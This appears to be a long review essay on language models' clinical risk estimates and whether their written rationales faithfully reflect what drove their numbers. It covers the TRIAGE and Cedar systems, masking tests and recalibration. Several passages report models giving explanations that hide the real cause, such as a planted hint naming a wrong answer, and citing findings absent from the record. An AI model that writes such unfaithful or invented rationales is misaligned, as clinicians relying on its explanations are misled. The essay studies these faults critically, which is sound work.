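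Generating the rationales takes computing time. TRIAGE took 167 milliseconds per patient on one high-end graphics processor, about a thousand times as long as GRU-D. This is an average over large batches, so a single patient would take longer. The delay hardly matters in an intensive care unit with 30 beds, but it would matter to a service that screens very many patients or a hospital without such a processor.

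### Two arguments and an unexplained balance

Jang and colleagues present TRIAGE as a method whose reasoning explains its score, and they tested this on 1,000 patients by deleting evidence. GPT-5.1 located the measurements that each rationale cited for the predicted outcome, and a program erased some or all of them and ran TRIAGE again. The more cited measurements the program erased, the less the new predictions agreed with the original ones, and agreement fell below chance when it erased them all. Erasing the same number of measurements at random made almost no difference. When the program erased half of the cited measurements, most of the sentences that depended on them disappeared from the new rationales, while most of the others remained.

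This is good evidence that the cited measurements affect the predicted risk, but the random deletions were a weak comparison. If a rationale said that consciousness was normal throughout, the program erased every consciousness score. Random deletion removed only a few values from each of many series, and the neighbouring values usually supply the same information. Erasing whole series at random would have been fairer. Deleting the cited measurements also left the evidence for the opposite outcome in place, so even a classifier that wrote no rationale would probably have changed its prediction.

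Two clinicians rated rationales for 30 patients on a scale from 1 to 5. They found TRIAGE's rationales more helpful than one-sided ones (4.55 against 3.93) and about equally correct. They rated GPT-5.1's rationales the most helpful (4.73), although GPT-5.1 ranked P12 patients less well than TRIAGE did.

A GPT-5.1 judge flagged 1.3% of TRIAGE's rationales for citing a finding or value that wasn't in the record. In one case, the rationale cited a normal level of troponin, a marker of heart damage, as a reason to expect survival, but nobody had measured the patient's troponin. The stated risk of death was 6%, and the patient survived.

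A more basic limitation of the format is that TRIAGE gets a graded risk by preventing the model from writing down how it weighs the two sides. A doctor who sees five reasons for survival, four for death and a risk of 20% could see very similar lists next to a risk of 40%. The text identifies evidence that probably mattered, but it doesn't show how the model got from that evidence to the number.

### When reasoning improves confidence

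Other experiments seem to contradict the idea that reasoning harms a model's probabilities. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked DeepSeek R1-32B, a model trained to reason at length, 270 questions on general knowledge and mathematics. The model had to state an answer and then its confidence in it. They controlled how long it reasoned by adding the word "Wait" to make it continue if it tried to stop early, and by cutting it off when it reached the limit.

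Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.56). The AUROC reached 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning and rose further with longer reasoning. Accuracy also rose, from about 40% to 63%, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The factual questions give clearer evidence, because 200 tokens of reasoning barely changed accuracy on them (51% to 53%) but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84.

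Podolak and Verma describe this as better calibration, but AUROC measures ranking, not calibration. Their figures show that the model remained very overconfident. After a few hundred tokens, its average confidence was about 95% when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. Since it was right 63% of the time, its overall average confidence was about 89%, or 26 percentage points too high.

They suggest that the model has no direct access to its own uncertainty and discovers it by writing out alternatives. In support, they had GPT-4o-mini read only the reasoning and estimate which answer DeepSeek would give. The uncertainty in those estimates separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did (0.84 against 0.85), but the two measures had a correlation of only 0.57, so they were not entirely the same signal. The claim of no direct access is also too strong,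 because the AUROC on factual questions without any reasoning was 0.66, well above chance.

Even so, the explanation fits the intensive care results. DeepSeek's instructions were to keep re-evaluating its confidence and to consider what it might have got wrong, so its reasoning included competing answers. The intensive care rationales, by contrast, mostly argued for one outcome.

### Reasoning about every possible answer

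*Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) tested more directly whether considering alternatives helps. All its prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so it compared kinds of reasoning and had no condition without reasoning. One prompt asked for an answer and a confidence in it. Another asked for a probability for every possible answer, adding up to 100%, and included "none of the above" when the question had no fixed list of answers.

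| Questions and model | ECE, one answer | ECE, all answers | AUROC, one answer | AUROC, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam (MedQA), GPT-4.1 | 0.053 | 0.073 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Harder medical exam (MedXpertQA), GPT-4.1 | 0.564 | 0.290 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Harder medical exam (MedXpertQA), Qwen3-4B | 0.808 | 0.472 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Diagnosis from case reports, GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.030 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
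| Olympiad mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 0.239 | 0.305 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Considering all the answers greatly reduced the calibration error on the harder medical questions. It slightly increased the error for GPT-4.1 on the easier examination and clearly increased it in mathematics. Wang and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning leads step by step to one result and leaves few plausible alternatives to compare.

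Part of the benefit may arise because a model that has to divide 100% among many options has less left for the one it rates most likely, which corrects overconfidence whether or not the model has reasoned more carefully. Qwen3-4B's results on the harder examination suggest this, because its calibration error fell by 0.34 but it became hardly any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-4.1 improved on both measures.

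This arithmetic doesn't help with a risk of death. There are only two outcomes, so a model that states 80% for death already implies 20% for survival, and asking for both numbers adds no constraint. Looking for evidence on each side could still help, but in intensive care, one sentence asking the model to do so produced only a small gain.

### A direct comparison with medical images

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence models stated with and without reasoning in medical visual question answering (VQA). Eight open-weight models answered 670 yes-or-no questions and 1,342 open questions about X-rays and other scans. The two prompts were identical except that one told the model to think step by step and write its reasoning before the answer.

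On the yes-or-no questions, reasoning raised the calibration error in all eight models, from an average of 0.21 to 0.26. On the open questions it lowered the error in five models and raised it in three, and the average hardly changed. Byun and colleagues conclude that no prompting strategy consistently improves calibration.

The ranking results are more favourable to reasoning. On both kinds of question, AUROC rose in six of the eight models. With Qwen3-VL-8B on yes-or-no questions, it rose from 0.60 to 0.73, while calibration error also rose slightly, from 0.184 to 0.208. Reasoning therefore made that model's confidence more informative but less accurate as a percentage. The paper doesn't give the models' accuracy under each of these prompts, so it is unclear whether they became more confident or less accurate.

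For open questions, the researchers also measured how far 20 answers from repeated runs agreed. Reasoning made this agreement better calibrated in all three Qwen models, and the calibration error in the largest fell from 0.351 to 0.223. It made calibration worse in both LLaVA models, which belong to an older family.

### Why the results differ

The four sets of experiments have little in common beyond the word "reasoning":

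| Work | Question | Number | Models | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Will this patient die? | Implicit probability of death | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-14B | Answering at once or after reasoning |
| Podolak and Verma | General knowledge, mathematics | Stated confidence | DeepSeek R1-32B | Length of reasoning, from none to about 3,500 tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | Medical and general questions, mathematics | Stated confidence | Six models, including GPT-4.1 | Reasoning about one answer or all |
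| Byun and colleagues | Medical images | Stated confidence | Eight open-weight models | No reasoning or about 140 tokens |

The sharpest contrast is probably due to the kind of number used. DeepSeek and the image models wrote their answer immediately before their confidence. An answer in that position would have made an implicit probability useless, because the next token would only have had to repeat the answer. A stated confidence can still reflect doubts in the reasoning, so a model can write "Cambridge" and then "80%". The collapse in intensive care is therefore a strong argument against reading the answer token's probability after ordinary reasoning, but a much weaker one against asking for a percentage.

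The effect of reasoning also depends on the kind of question. A model that doesn't know where someone was born may name two different cities while it reasons, which is a sign that its answer could be wrong. When a model estimates a patient's risk of death, it can use reasoning to identify findings that raise the risk and others that lower it, but not to learn how often patients with that mixture of findings die in a particular hospital.

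A doctor who wants a written risk of death needs a different comparison, in which the same model gives a percentage for the same patients with and without reasoning. Jang and colleagues used both kinds of prompt, but they counted distinct values for one and measured accuracy for the other. Kuo and colleagues came closest to this comparison, in patients with brain haemorrhage. GPT-5.3 gave fewer survivors a risk of at least 50% when asked to reason step by step than when given the plainest prompt, but they ran each prompt only once.

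## Paediatric diabetes: whether the cited findings move the number

A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its estimate, even when the estimate is good. For one experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even where it was wrong, and wrote explanations that defended the choice without mentioning the pattern.

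A risk percentage could have the same fault. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks for it in Cedar, a system that predicts outcomes in young people with diabetes and lists chart values to support each probability.

The records came from Texas Children's Hospital in Houston and covered 2,489 patients with type 2 diabetes and 4,018 with type 1. Cedar uses records from the first 18 months after diagnosis to predict the patient's condition at 24 months. For type 2 diabetes it predicts three complications: hypertension, dyslipidaemia (unhealthy levels of fats in the blood) and microalbuminuria (protein in the urine, an early sign of kidney damage). It also predicts four treatment goals, such as keeping blood sugar at target or managing without insulin. For type 1 it predicts the same three complications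 and the blood sugar goal. The researchers removed the measurement or drug that defines each outcome, such as the cholesterol values for dyslipidaemia, so that the models could not take the answer directly from the records.

Cedar runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and calls it five times per patient:

1. The first call receives the record and two or three sentences of background from guidelines and trials. The model writes a probability, then a table of chart values with the visit, direction and importance of each, and finally its reasoning.
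2. A program checks every cited value against the record, and a second call reviews the evidence and may revise the probability.
3. Three more calls repeat the first with some randomness, and the program averages their probabilities.

The final probability is halfway between the results of steps 2 and 3. If the reviewed probability is 60% and the three repeats average 50%, Cedar gives 55%.

### Trained classifiers, a simple rule and a single prompt

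Cedar's mean AUROC for type 2 diabetes was 0.815, compared with 0.700 for conventional classifiers such as XGBoost and 0.656 for classifiers that treat the visits as a sequence. For type 1 it was 0.756, compared with 0.631 and 0.603. The averages for the classifiers include some weak ones. The table compares Cedar with the best of the eight classifiers for each type 2 outcome, and with a rule that repeats the patient's last recorded state.

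| Outcome at 24 months | Patients with it | AUROC, best classifier | AUROC, last state repeated | AUROC, Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar at target | 48.3% | 0.811 | 0.777 | 0.838 |
| Managing without insulin | 36.7% | 0.866 | 0.804 | 0.881 |
| At target on metformin alone | 33.5% | 0.779 | 0.767 | 0.842 |
| At target on a GLP-1 drug | 44.3% | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.739 |
| Dyslipidaemia | 58.7% | 0.576 | 0.747 | 0.782 |
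| Hypertension | 8.9% | 0.732 | 0.711 | 0.778 |
| Microalbuminuria | 25.6% | 0.736 | 0.872 | 0.846 |

Cedar scored higher than the best classifier on all seven outcomes, by 0.077 on average, but the confidence intervals were clearly separate only for dyslipidaemia. In type 1 diabetes, a trained classifier scored slightly higher than Cedar on two of the four outcomes.

The simple rule of repeating the last recorded state casts doubt on Cedar's two largest leads, for dyslipidaemia and microalbuminuria, because it worked much better than any trained classifier. The comparison is approximate, since the researchers could apply the rule only to patients whose earlier state they could recover. A classifier given the earlier state should have learned to use it. Palacios and colleagues write that every type of model had this information, but their list of inputs includes no diagnosis of either condition.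 Cedar cited the patient's earlier state in 70 of 82 cases that the researchers examined closely. The classifiers may have lacked the most useful fact in the chart, or they may have learned poorly from a few hundred patients. Neither would mean that Cedar reasons better about blood fats or kidneys.

A single prompt to the same Claude model ranked patients about as well as the full Cedar pipeline. In type 2 diabetes, the mean AUROC was 0.806 for single prompts and 0.812 for versions of Cedar. In type 1, the means were 0.750 and 0.753. The two approaches also made mistakes on nearly the same patients. A single prompt cost about 0.6 cents per patient, and Cedar cost about 10 cents. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that a hospital could run itself, Cedar's extra calls raised the AUROC by 0.099 on average. With Claude, Cedar is worth using only if its citations are useful enough to justify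 the higher cost.

The probabilities were inaccurate even though the ranking was good. For hypertension, Cedar's Brier score was 0.436, worse than the 0.080 for a forecast that gave every patient the same risk. Cedar typically stated a risk of 60 to 72% for patients it wrongly expected to have hypertension, although fewer than 9% of all patients had the condition.

### Cited values that match the chart

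As part of the audit, a program compared 70,246 values cited by Cedar, about 28 per prediction, with the record to check that none were invented. Only 4 failed to match. Three of these were in predictions about metformin and one was in a prediction about microalbuminuria.

The check allowed an error of 0.5 or 5% of the true value, whichever was larger. For a blood glucose of 200 mg/dL, that means 10 mg/dL either way, which is reasonable. But a child's creatinine is usually below 1 mg/dL, so Cedar could have cited a creatinine of 0.4 as 0.9 and passed. The number of errors is probably still low, because copying a value from the prompt is easy for a current model.

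In 4 of the 82 closely examined cases, Cedar's reasoning relied on physiologically impossible levels of C-peptide, a marker of the body's own insulin production. The citations matched the chart, but a doctor should have questioned the measurements.

The labels beside the values were also misleading. Cedar marked each finding as increasing or decreasing "risk", but the word usually referred to harm to the patient, even when the predicted outcome was desirable. In a prediction about managing without insulin, for example, high blood glucose might be marked as increasing risk, and a reader who took the label literally would think it made that outcome more likely, when it makes it less likely. Palacios and colleagues recommend "supports outcome" and "opposes outcome" instead.

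### Hiding the evidence and asking again

An accurate citation may still have had no effect on the probability. To test this, the researchers took 70 predictions in type 2 diabetes and 40 in type 1, hid some of the chart values and ran Cedar's first call again. They calculated two scores.

**Sufficiency** measures whether the cited values are enough to reproduce the probability. The researchers hid everything Cedar had not cited and calculated:

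sufficiency = 1 − |probability from the full record − probability from the cited values alone|

The mean was 0.95 in both types of diabetes, so the probability moved by only 5 percentage points on average.

**Comprehensiveness** measures whether individual citations are necessary. The researchers hid one cited value at a time and counted how often the probability moved by at least 10 percentage points. This happened for 8% of citations in type 2 diabetes and 5% in type 1, giving scores of 0.08 and 0.05. (In ERASER, the evaluation framework from which both names come, comprehensiveness means removing all the cited evidence at once, so the scores aren't comparable with those in other papers.)

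The cited values are enough together even though hardly any is needed alone. This can happen when the findings overlap. In an invented example, a model gives a 14-year-old girl a 70% risk of microalbuminuria and cites three findings that all suggest her diabetes is poorly controlled: a high HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months), a high fasting glucose and an admission for ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of insufficient insulin).

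| What the model sees | Stated risk | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 70% | – |
| Only the three cited findings | 67% | 3 |
| Everything except HbA1c | 66% | 4 |
| Everything except fasting glucose | 68% | 2 |
| Everything except the admission | 67% | 3 |
| Everything except HbA1c and glucose | 54% | 16 |
| Everything except all three | 30% | 40 |

Sufficiency is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. Comprehensiveness is 0 out of 3 because removing any one finding changes the risk by less than 10 points, even though the three together account for 40 points. When one is hidden, the other two still give the model evidence of poor control.

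These two scores can't distinguish redundant evidence from evidence the model doesn't use. A model that gave every child a 70% risk without using the chart would have a sufficiency of 1 and a comprehensiveness of 0. The last row of the table separates the two explanations, and Palacios and colleagues ran a similar test. They hid the values Cedar had cited cumulatively, starting with those it had rated most important. Hiding the top one moved the probability by 0.11 on average, and hiding the top ten moved it by 0.32. Hiding ten randomly chosen values moved it by 0.065. This is good evidence that the cited values affected the probability.

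The random comparison was easy to beat, however. Of the 47 kinds of input for type 2 diabetes, 22 were demographic or social facts, such as the family's language or a parent's employment, and adding the social facts did not improve any type of model. Many of the randomly hidden values would therefore have been ones a sensible forecaster would not rely on. Hiding ten medically plausible values that Cedar had not cited would have been a harder test of whether it cites the right ones.

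A list of about 30 citations can also make a prediction look more complex than it is. In the 70 closely examined cases where the earlier state was known, Cedar's prediction repeated it 64 times, and the earlier state was typically its top citation. When the researchers gave Claude only the history of the outcome, including measurements withheld from Cedar, its mean AUROC was 0.79. When they gave it everything else in the record instead, the mean was 0.67. The patient's last known state may explain most of a typical prediction better than the full list does. Of the 33 wrong predictions that the researchers could check, 28 repeated the last state of a patient whose condition then changed.

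### What masking leaves untested

The masking experiments changed the chart but not the written reasoning. An XGBoost classifier that printed its most influential variables could pass the same tests without any written reasoning. Suppose Cedar's text attributes a girl's risk to weight gain that has worsened her insulin resistance. Hiding her weight can show whether weight affected the probability, but not whether insulin resistance played any part.

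In Cedar's case the text could not have produced the number, because the model writes the probability first. The researchers chose this order so that a reply cut short would still contain a probability. The text might still accurately describe what influenced the number. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) makes the general point that reasoning can be faithful even when it comes after the decision.

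The final probability is less closely connected to the text than the audit suggests, because half of it comes from three repeated calls whose rationales the doctor never sees. The masking tests used only the probability from the first call, which the doctor doesn't receive, though it is probably close to the final probability for most patients.

Cedar's table can include evidence on both sides, unlike the one-sided rationales that models often wrote for intensive care patients. But like TRIAGE's paired rationales, it doesn't show how the model weighed the two sides. The importance ratings are too coarse for a reader to recalculate the percentage. Even a matching result would be weak evidence that the cited findings determined the percentage, as is agreement between a percentage and its risk category.

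### Specialists who repeated the errors

A rationale that doesn't fully explain the number would still be a useful safeguard if doctors could use it to recognise a bad prediction. Palacios and colleagues gave two paediatric endocrinologists Cedar's citations and reasoning for 63 predictions in type 2 diabetes, 31 of them wrong. The specialists saw neither the probability nor the outcome, and were asked which prediction the rationale supported.

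The two specialists named Cedar's own prediction in 92.1% and 88.9% of cases, so the text evidently made its conclusion clear, even when that conclusion was wrong. Of Cedar's 31 wrong predictions, both specialists reached the same wrong answer in 24, one did in 5, and neither did in 2. On average, they rated the rationales' usefulness 4.68 and 3.95 out of 5, with no significant difference between right and wrong predictions.

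The specialists agreed with Cedar so often that they were bound to miss most of its errors. The first specialist disagreed with it 5 times and the second 7 times, and the published counts imply that 9 of these 12 disagreements were about wrong predictions. A specialist's disagreement was therefore a useful but rare warning. The specialists rejected Cedar's conclusion in 9 of 62 judgements when it was wrong (15%) and in 3 of 64 when it was right (5%).

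The task partly explains this result, because the researchers asked the specialists what the rationale supported rather than what they thought would happen, and a careful reader should answer in line with the text. Palacios and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists, who saw only the evidence Cedar had selected, might have caught more errors with the full chart. Both specialists also co-wrote the paper, which could have affected the usefulness ratings more than it affected the count of repeated errors.

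In a much smaller review, the clinician could see the notes. Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, tested REVEAL, a method for predicting type 2 diabetes in adults. Llama 3.1-8B writes ten explanations, each with a prediction of true or false instead of a percentage. A smaller model scores them, and the final prediction is the majority among the highest-scoring ones. A senior endocrinologist judged each patient's risk from the last two clinical notes and again after reading REVEAL's explanation, and the two judgements were the same in every case.

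The paper prints four of the cases, and in two of them the endocrinologist was right and REVEAL was wrong:

- REVEAL predicted diabetes for a 40-year-old woman who did not develop it. Under the heading "Hypertriglyceridemia", which means high levels of a blood fat, the explanation cited a slightly raised glucose. It also counted her asthma and cough as possible signs of insulin resistance. The endocrinologist called the statement about blood fats inaccurate and thought she was not yet at high risk.
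- REVEAL predicted no diabetes for a man with a body mass index of 55.7, mainly because his HbA1c was normal. The endocrinologist gave more weight to his severe obesity and Hispanic ethnicity, and he did develop diabetes.

In a third case, both the endocrinologist and REVEAL predicted diabetes in a woman with obesity and a family history, but the records contained no later diagnosis.

Chaturvedi and colleagues take the unchanged judgements as a sign that the explanations are not unduly persuasive, but they could equally mean that the explanations added nothing useful. The endocrinologist had also committed to an opinion before reading each explanation, which makes a change of mind less likely than in a clinic where the computer's answer appears first. One clinician and a handful of cases are too few to show which interpretation is right, but the two corrected errors illustrate the value of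 having the notes. The explanation for the man's case mentioned his obesity and dismissed it, and a reader needed independent judgement rather than more explanation to see that this was wrong.

### Removing findings from examination questions

Researchers have tested more models on examination questions than on patient risks. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) put 100 medical licensing questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered with at most five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote the words in the question it relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. This removed evidence from the question, much as Palacios and colleagues hid values in the chart, although the researchers describe it as removing reasoning steps.

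Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues say that removals helped more often than they harmed, and they see this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Their figures show removals helping more often only when right and wrong answers are considered separately. For GPT-5, the published figures imply that a removal spoiled a right answer roughly 5% of the time and corrected a wrong one roughly 33% of the time. Because GPT-5 had answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 incorrectly, removals spoiled more answers than they corrected. The accuracy of all three models fell slightly. The high correction rate among those 8 questions may mean only that GPT-5 was unsure about them and almost any change could have altered its answer.

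Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence of unfaithfulness. The researchers added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of its replies. Because the researchers had added the hint themselves, they knew what had changed the answer and could check whether the explanation mentioned it. Following a hint can be reasonable, since a user who states the answer may well know it, but the models were wrong to present the answer as a conclusion from the patient's symptoms. The experiment most like that of Turpin and colleagues, in which the correct answers to the example questions were all in the same position, hardly affected these newer models.

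Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 licensing questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted each concept from the question in turn. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The share was 21.2% when the original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong. The researchers call this a "correctness paradox", meaning that right answers seem to have less faithful rationales than wrong ones.

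Redundancy could explain much of the paradox. If a man has crushing chest pain, a typical ECG and a high troponin, deleting any one of them leaves enough evidence to diagnose a heart attack. A model that cites all three would score zero, though all three may have influenced it. Easy questions tend to contain several such clues, and models usually get them right. The results fit this explanation. For the model MiniMax-M2.5, only 3.5% of deletions changed the answer on easy questions, compared with 38.2% on hard ones. Deleting several concepts together, as in the cumulative test of Cedar, would help distinguish redundant evidence from evidence the model ignored.

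Random variation could also make a model seem more faithful than it is. OpenBioLLM gave its most common answer in about 73% of repeated runs of the same question, so its answer could change more than a quarter of the time with nothing deleted. If the deletion tests had the same randomness, its faithfulness score of 28% may contain no information about its rationales. The objection is weaker for MedGemma, which repeated its answer 96% of the time and scored 23%.

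The paper's own example shows another problem with the method. The case describes a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. Two of the five cited concepts, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions about the baby rather than findings in the case as the paper summarises it. It is unclear what the researchers deleted to test these two concepts, yet both count as having changed the answer.

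### Editing the reasoning itself

A more direct test keeps the question the same and changes the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* introduced one version in 2023, which cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and asks for the answer at that point. If the model gives the same answer with only the first half of its reasoning, the second half can't have determined that answer.

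*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies a similar idea to 486 medical questions and reports that removing any one reasoning step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. This result is also hard to interpret, because later steps often repeat what earlier ones established. The paper allows for a middle possibility it calls scaffolding, in which writing out the reasoning makes the answer more accurate even though no particular step is needed.

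*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) uses both kinds of test. One reverses an important finding in the question, for example from "reports fever" to "does not report fever". The models' reasoning mentioned the new wording in only 10.5% of cases, and in only 2.9% did it do so and the answer also change. Some of the reasoning may have reflected the change in other words, such as "afebrile". The other test corrupts the written reasoning, which left accuracy almost unchanged except in two models that wrote very little reasoning to begin with. Accuracy could have stayed stable because answers switched in both directions, but together the results suggest that the written reasoning had little effect on these models' answers. Asking for reasoning also lowered some models' accuracy, by 10.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B. The models named in these results are small open-weight ones, mostly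 with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to Claude or GPT-5.

Experiments of this kind remain rare in medicine. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo called faithfulness the least well covered part of the field. They identified only one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that removed evidence to see whether the answer changed. All the question-based tests also register an effect only when the model switches to another option, so they would miss a step that raised its estimate of a patient's risk from 20% to 40% if the answer stayed "no". Editing the reasoning before a model states a percentage would reveal such a shift. Cedar can't be tested in this way unless it writes its reasoning before the percentage.

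## Correcting the number by recalibration, prompting and training

Many language models rank patients well by risk but produce the wrong percentages. A hospital can correct each percentage after the model outputs it, change the prompt, or train the model further. These remedies differ in how much data they need and in how they affect the match between the written reasoning and the number.

### Recalibrating the 100 patients

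Recalibration leaves the model alone and passes its number through a formula. The usual version, logistic recalibration, works on log-odds:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p), where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the stated risk and p′ is the corrected one. The constant a moves every risk up or down, and b spreads the risks out or draws them together. To find a and b, an analyst fits a logistic regression to patients with known outcomes, using the log-odds of the stated risk as the only predictor.

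In the cohort of 100 patients, the model gave 20 patients a risk of 60% and the other 80 a risk of 20%. The best values are about −1.14 for a and 1.82 for b.

| Stated risk | Log-odds | After the formula | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | −1.14 + 1.82 × 0.41 = −0.40 | 40% |
| 20% | −1.39 | −1.14 − 1.82 × 1.39 = −3.67 | 2.5% |

Because b is positive, the order of the patients doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.83. The Brier score falls from 0.100 to 0.068, as it does with the relabelled risks.

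Net benefit measures what this improvement is worth to someone who acts on the number. It subtracts needless interventions from useful ones, at an exchange rate that depends on the treatment threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

A hospital that sends a specialist team to every patient with a risk above 15% implicitly accepts up to 85 needless visits for every 15 useful ones. It therefore treats the harm of a needless visit as 15/85, or about 0.176, of the benefit of a useful one.

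| Risks used | Visits to patients who die | Visits to survivors | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 10 | 90 | 0.10 − 0.90 × 0.176 = −0.059 |
| Corrected | 8 | 12 | 0.08 − 0.12 × 0.176 = +0.059 |
| No visits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hospital would do better to send the team to nobody than to choose patients by the stated risks. Choosing by the corrected risks misses two of the ten deaths, but is worth as much as making about six useful visits per 100 patients and no needless ones. Recalibration improves a decision only when it moves patients across the threshold. At a threshold of 30%, the stated and corrected risks select the same 20 patients, so recalibration changes nothing.

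These figures make the method look better than it is, because the formula was fitted and tested on the same patients. With two stated values and two adjustable parameters, the formula reproduces whatever death rates this group had. Two deaths among 80 patients are compatible with a true risk from 0.3% to 9%, so the corrected 2.5% could be far off for the next 80. A fair test fits a and b on one set of patients and scores the result on another.

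The formula also can't separate patients who received the same number. If a model gives everyone a one-in-three chance of sepsis, recalibration gives everyone the base rate. A formula fits only one combination of model, prompt and patient group. When Gao and colleagues added the patient's sex to the prompt, Llama3's estimates of heart failure risk fell from far too high to about right. A correction fitted before that change would have lowered the new estimates almost to zero.

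### Recalibration on hospital records

*MedJev* tests recalibration on records from the Boston hospital that supplied the data for MIMIC-IV, with separate patients for fitting and testing. A program reads an implicit probability from the model's tokens for the two possible answers, so the model doesn't write a percentage or a rationale.

Logistic recalibration, fitted separately for each outcome, reduced the calibration error, as the table shows. The error was largest for death, with a mean stated risk of 31.2% against 2.6% observed. The table also includes XGBoost, trained on up to 1,000 local patients, for comparison.

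| Outcome | Observed rate | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after | ECE, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.926 | 0.286 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 22.9% | 0.688 | 0.191 | 0.027 | 0.059 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.671 | 0.272 | 0.024 | 0.046 |
| Admission, judged at emergency triage | 37.9% | 0.745 | 0.147 | 0.041 | 0.042 |

Recalibrating the model with two parameters made it about as well calibrated as a classifier trained on local outcomes. This did not improve its ranking of patients by risk, which remained mediocre for every outcome except death. The high AUROC for death may be somewhat inflated, because the developers had adapted the model on clinical notes from the same hospital.

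The abstract's claim that 50 to 200 patients with known outcomes are enough for recalibration is too optimistic for a rare outcome. With 50 patients, the calibration error for death was about 0.03, which is worse than the 0.026 from stating 0% for everyone. A random sample of 50 patients would contain no deaths about a quarter of the time (0.974^50), and the best-fitting formula would then push every risk to zero. With 200 patients, the errors ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across outcomes, so the figure of 0.007 probably required more patients.

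Corrections did not transfer reliably between tasks. The researchers fitted a correction to the model's confidence on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, and applied it to three other sets. The calibration error rose from 0.028 to 0.038 on one, barely changed on another (0.063 to 0.061), and rose from 0.071 to 0.112 on a set of diagnostic case reports.

The study did not test applying a correction for one patient outcome to another, but the averages suggest that the correction for death would make the risk of readmission far too low. Correcting the stated risk of death means dividing its odds by about 17. If the stated risks of readmission were too high throughout, they averaged roughly 48%. Dividing those odds by 17 would give a risk of about 5%, but 20.5% of patients were readmitted.

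### Correcting a list of diagnoses

Logistic recalibration handles one outcome at a time. When a doctor wants probabilities that add up to 100% across several competing diagnoses, the standard correction is temperature scaling. It divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature, then converts them into probabilities using softmax, which extends the exponential formula for Yes and No to any number of categories.

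A model that states its probabilities in words gives no raw scores. Wang and colleagues show that treating the stated probabilities as raw scores and applying softmax to them distorts them. With two categories, a stated 99% becomes 73%, and no answer can be higher than that. With 60 categories, even a stated 100% becomes 4.4%.

Their remedy is to undo the softmax first. The program takes the logarithm of each stated probability, divides it by the temperature and then applies softmax. Suppose a model states 70% for pneumonia, 20% for heart failure and 10% for a blood clot in the lung. A temperature of 2 amounts to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling, which gives 52%, 28% and 20%. A temperature above 1 makes the list less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. (A stated probability of 0% has no finite logarithm, so a program has to replace it with a small value.)

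Wang and colleagues tested this on everyday text rather than clinical cases. When Mixtral, an open-weight model, sorted messages into six emotions, a temperature of 1.75 lowered its calibration error from 0.169 to 0.049. Claude 3 was underconfident about whether film reviews were positive, and a temperature of 0.64 lowered its error from 0.052 to 0.010.

With only two outcomes, temperature scaling is logistic recalibration with a fixed at 0 and b equal to 1 divided by the temperature. It can't move a risk from one side of 50% to the other, so it is poorly suited to correcting a wrong base rate. In the 100-patient cohort, the best-fitting temperature is about 0.46. It correctly lowers the 20% risk to 5%, but raises the 60% risk to 71%, further from the observed 40%.

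### Telling the model how common the outcome is

If a model's main fault is that it lacks the base rate, the simplest remedy would be to put the base rate in the prompt. This needs no formula, and the model can use the base rate in its reasoning. There is little evidence on whether this works.

The prompt in *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* includes the warning "Mortality is rare" and reserves high probabilities for patients at extreme risk. The paper reports no comparison without the warning, so its effect is unknown, but it was clearly not enough to prevent overestimation. In one test, 5.4% of 996 patients died, yet a system built entirely from the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave 62% of the survivors a risk above 50%. Only about 6% of the patients it placed above 50% died, hardly more than in the whole group. The amount of overestimation differed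 greatly between models given the same warning. With the larger gpt-oss-120b in every role, 23% of survivors were given a risk above 50%.

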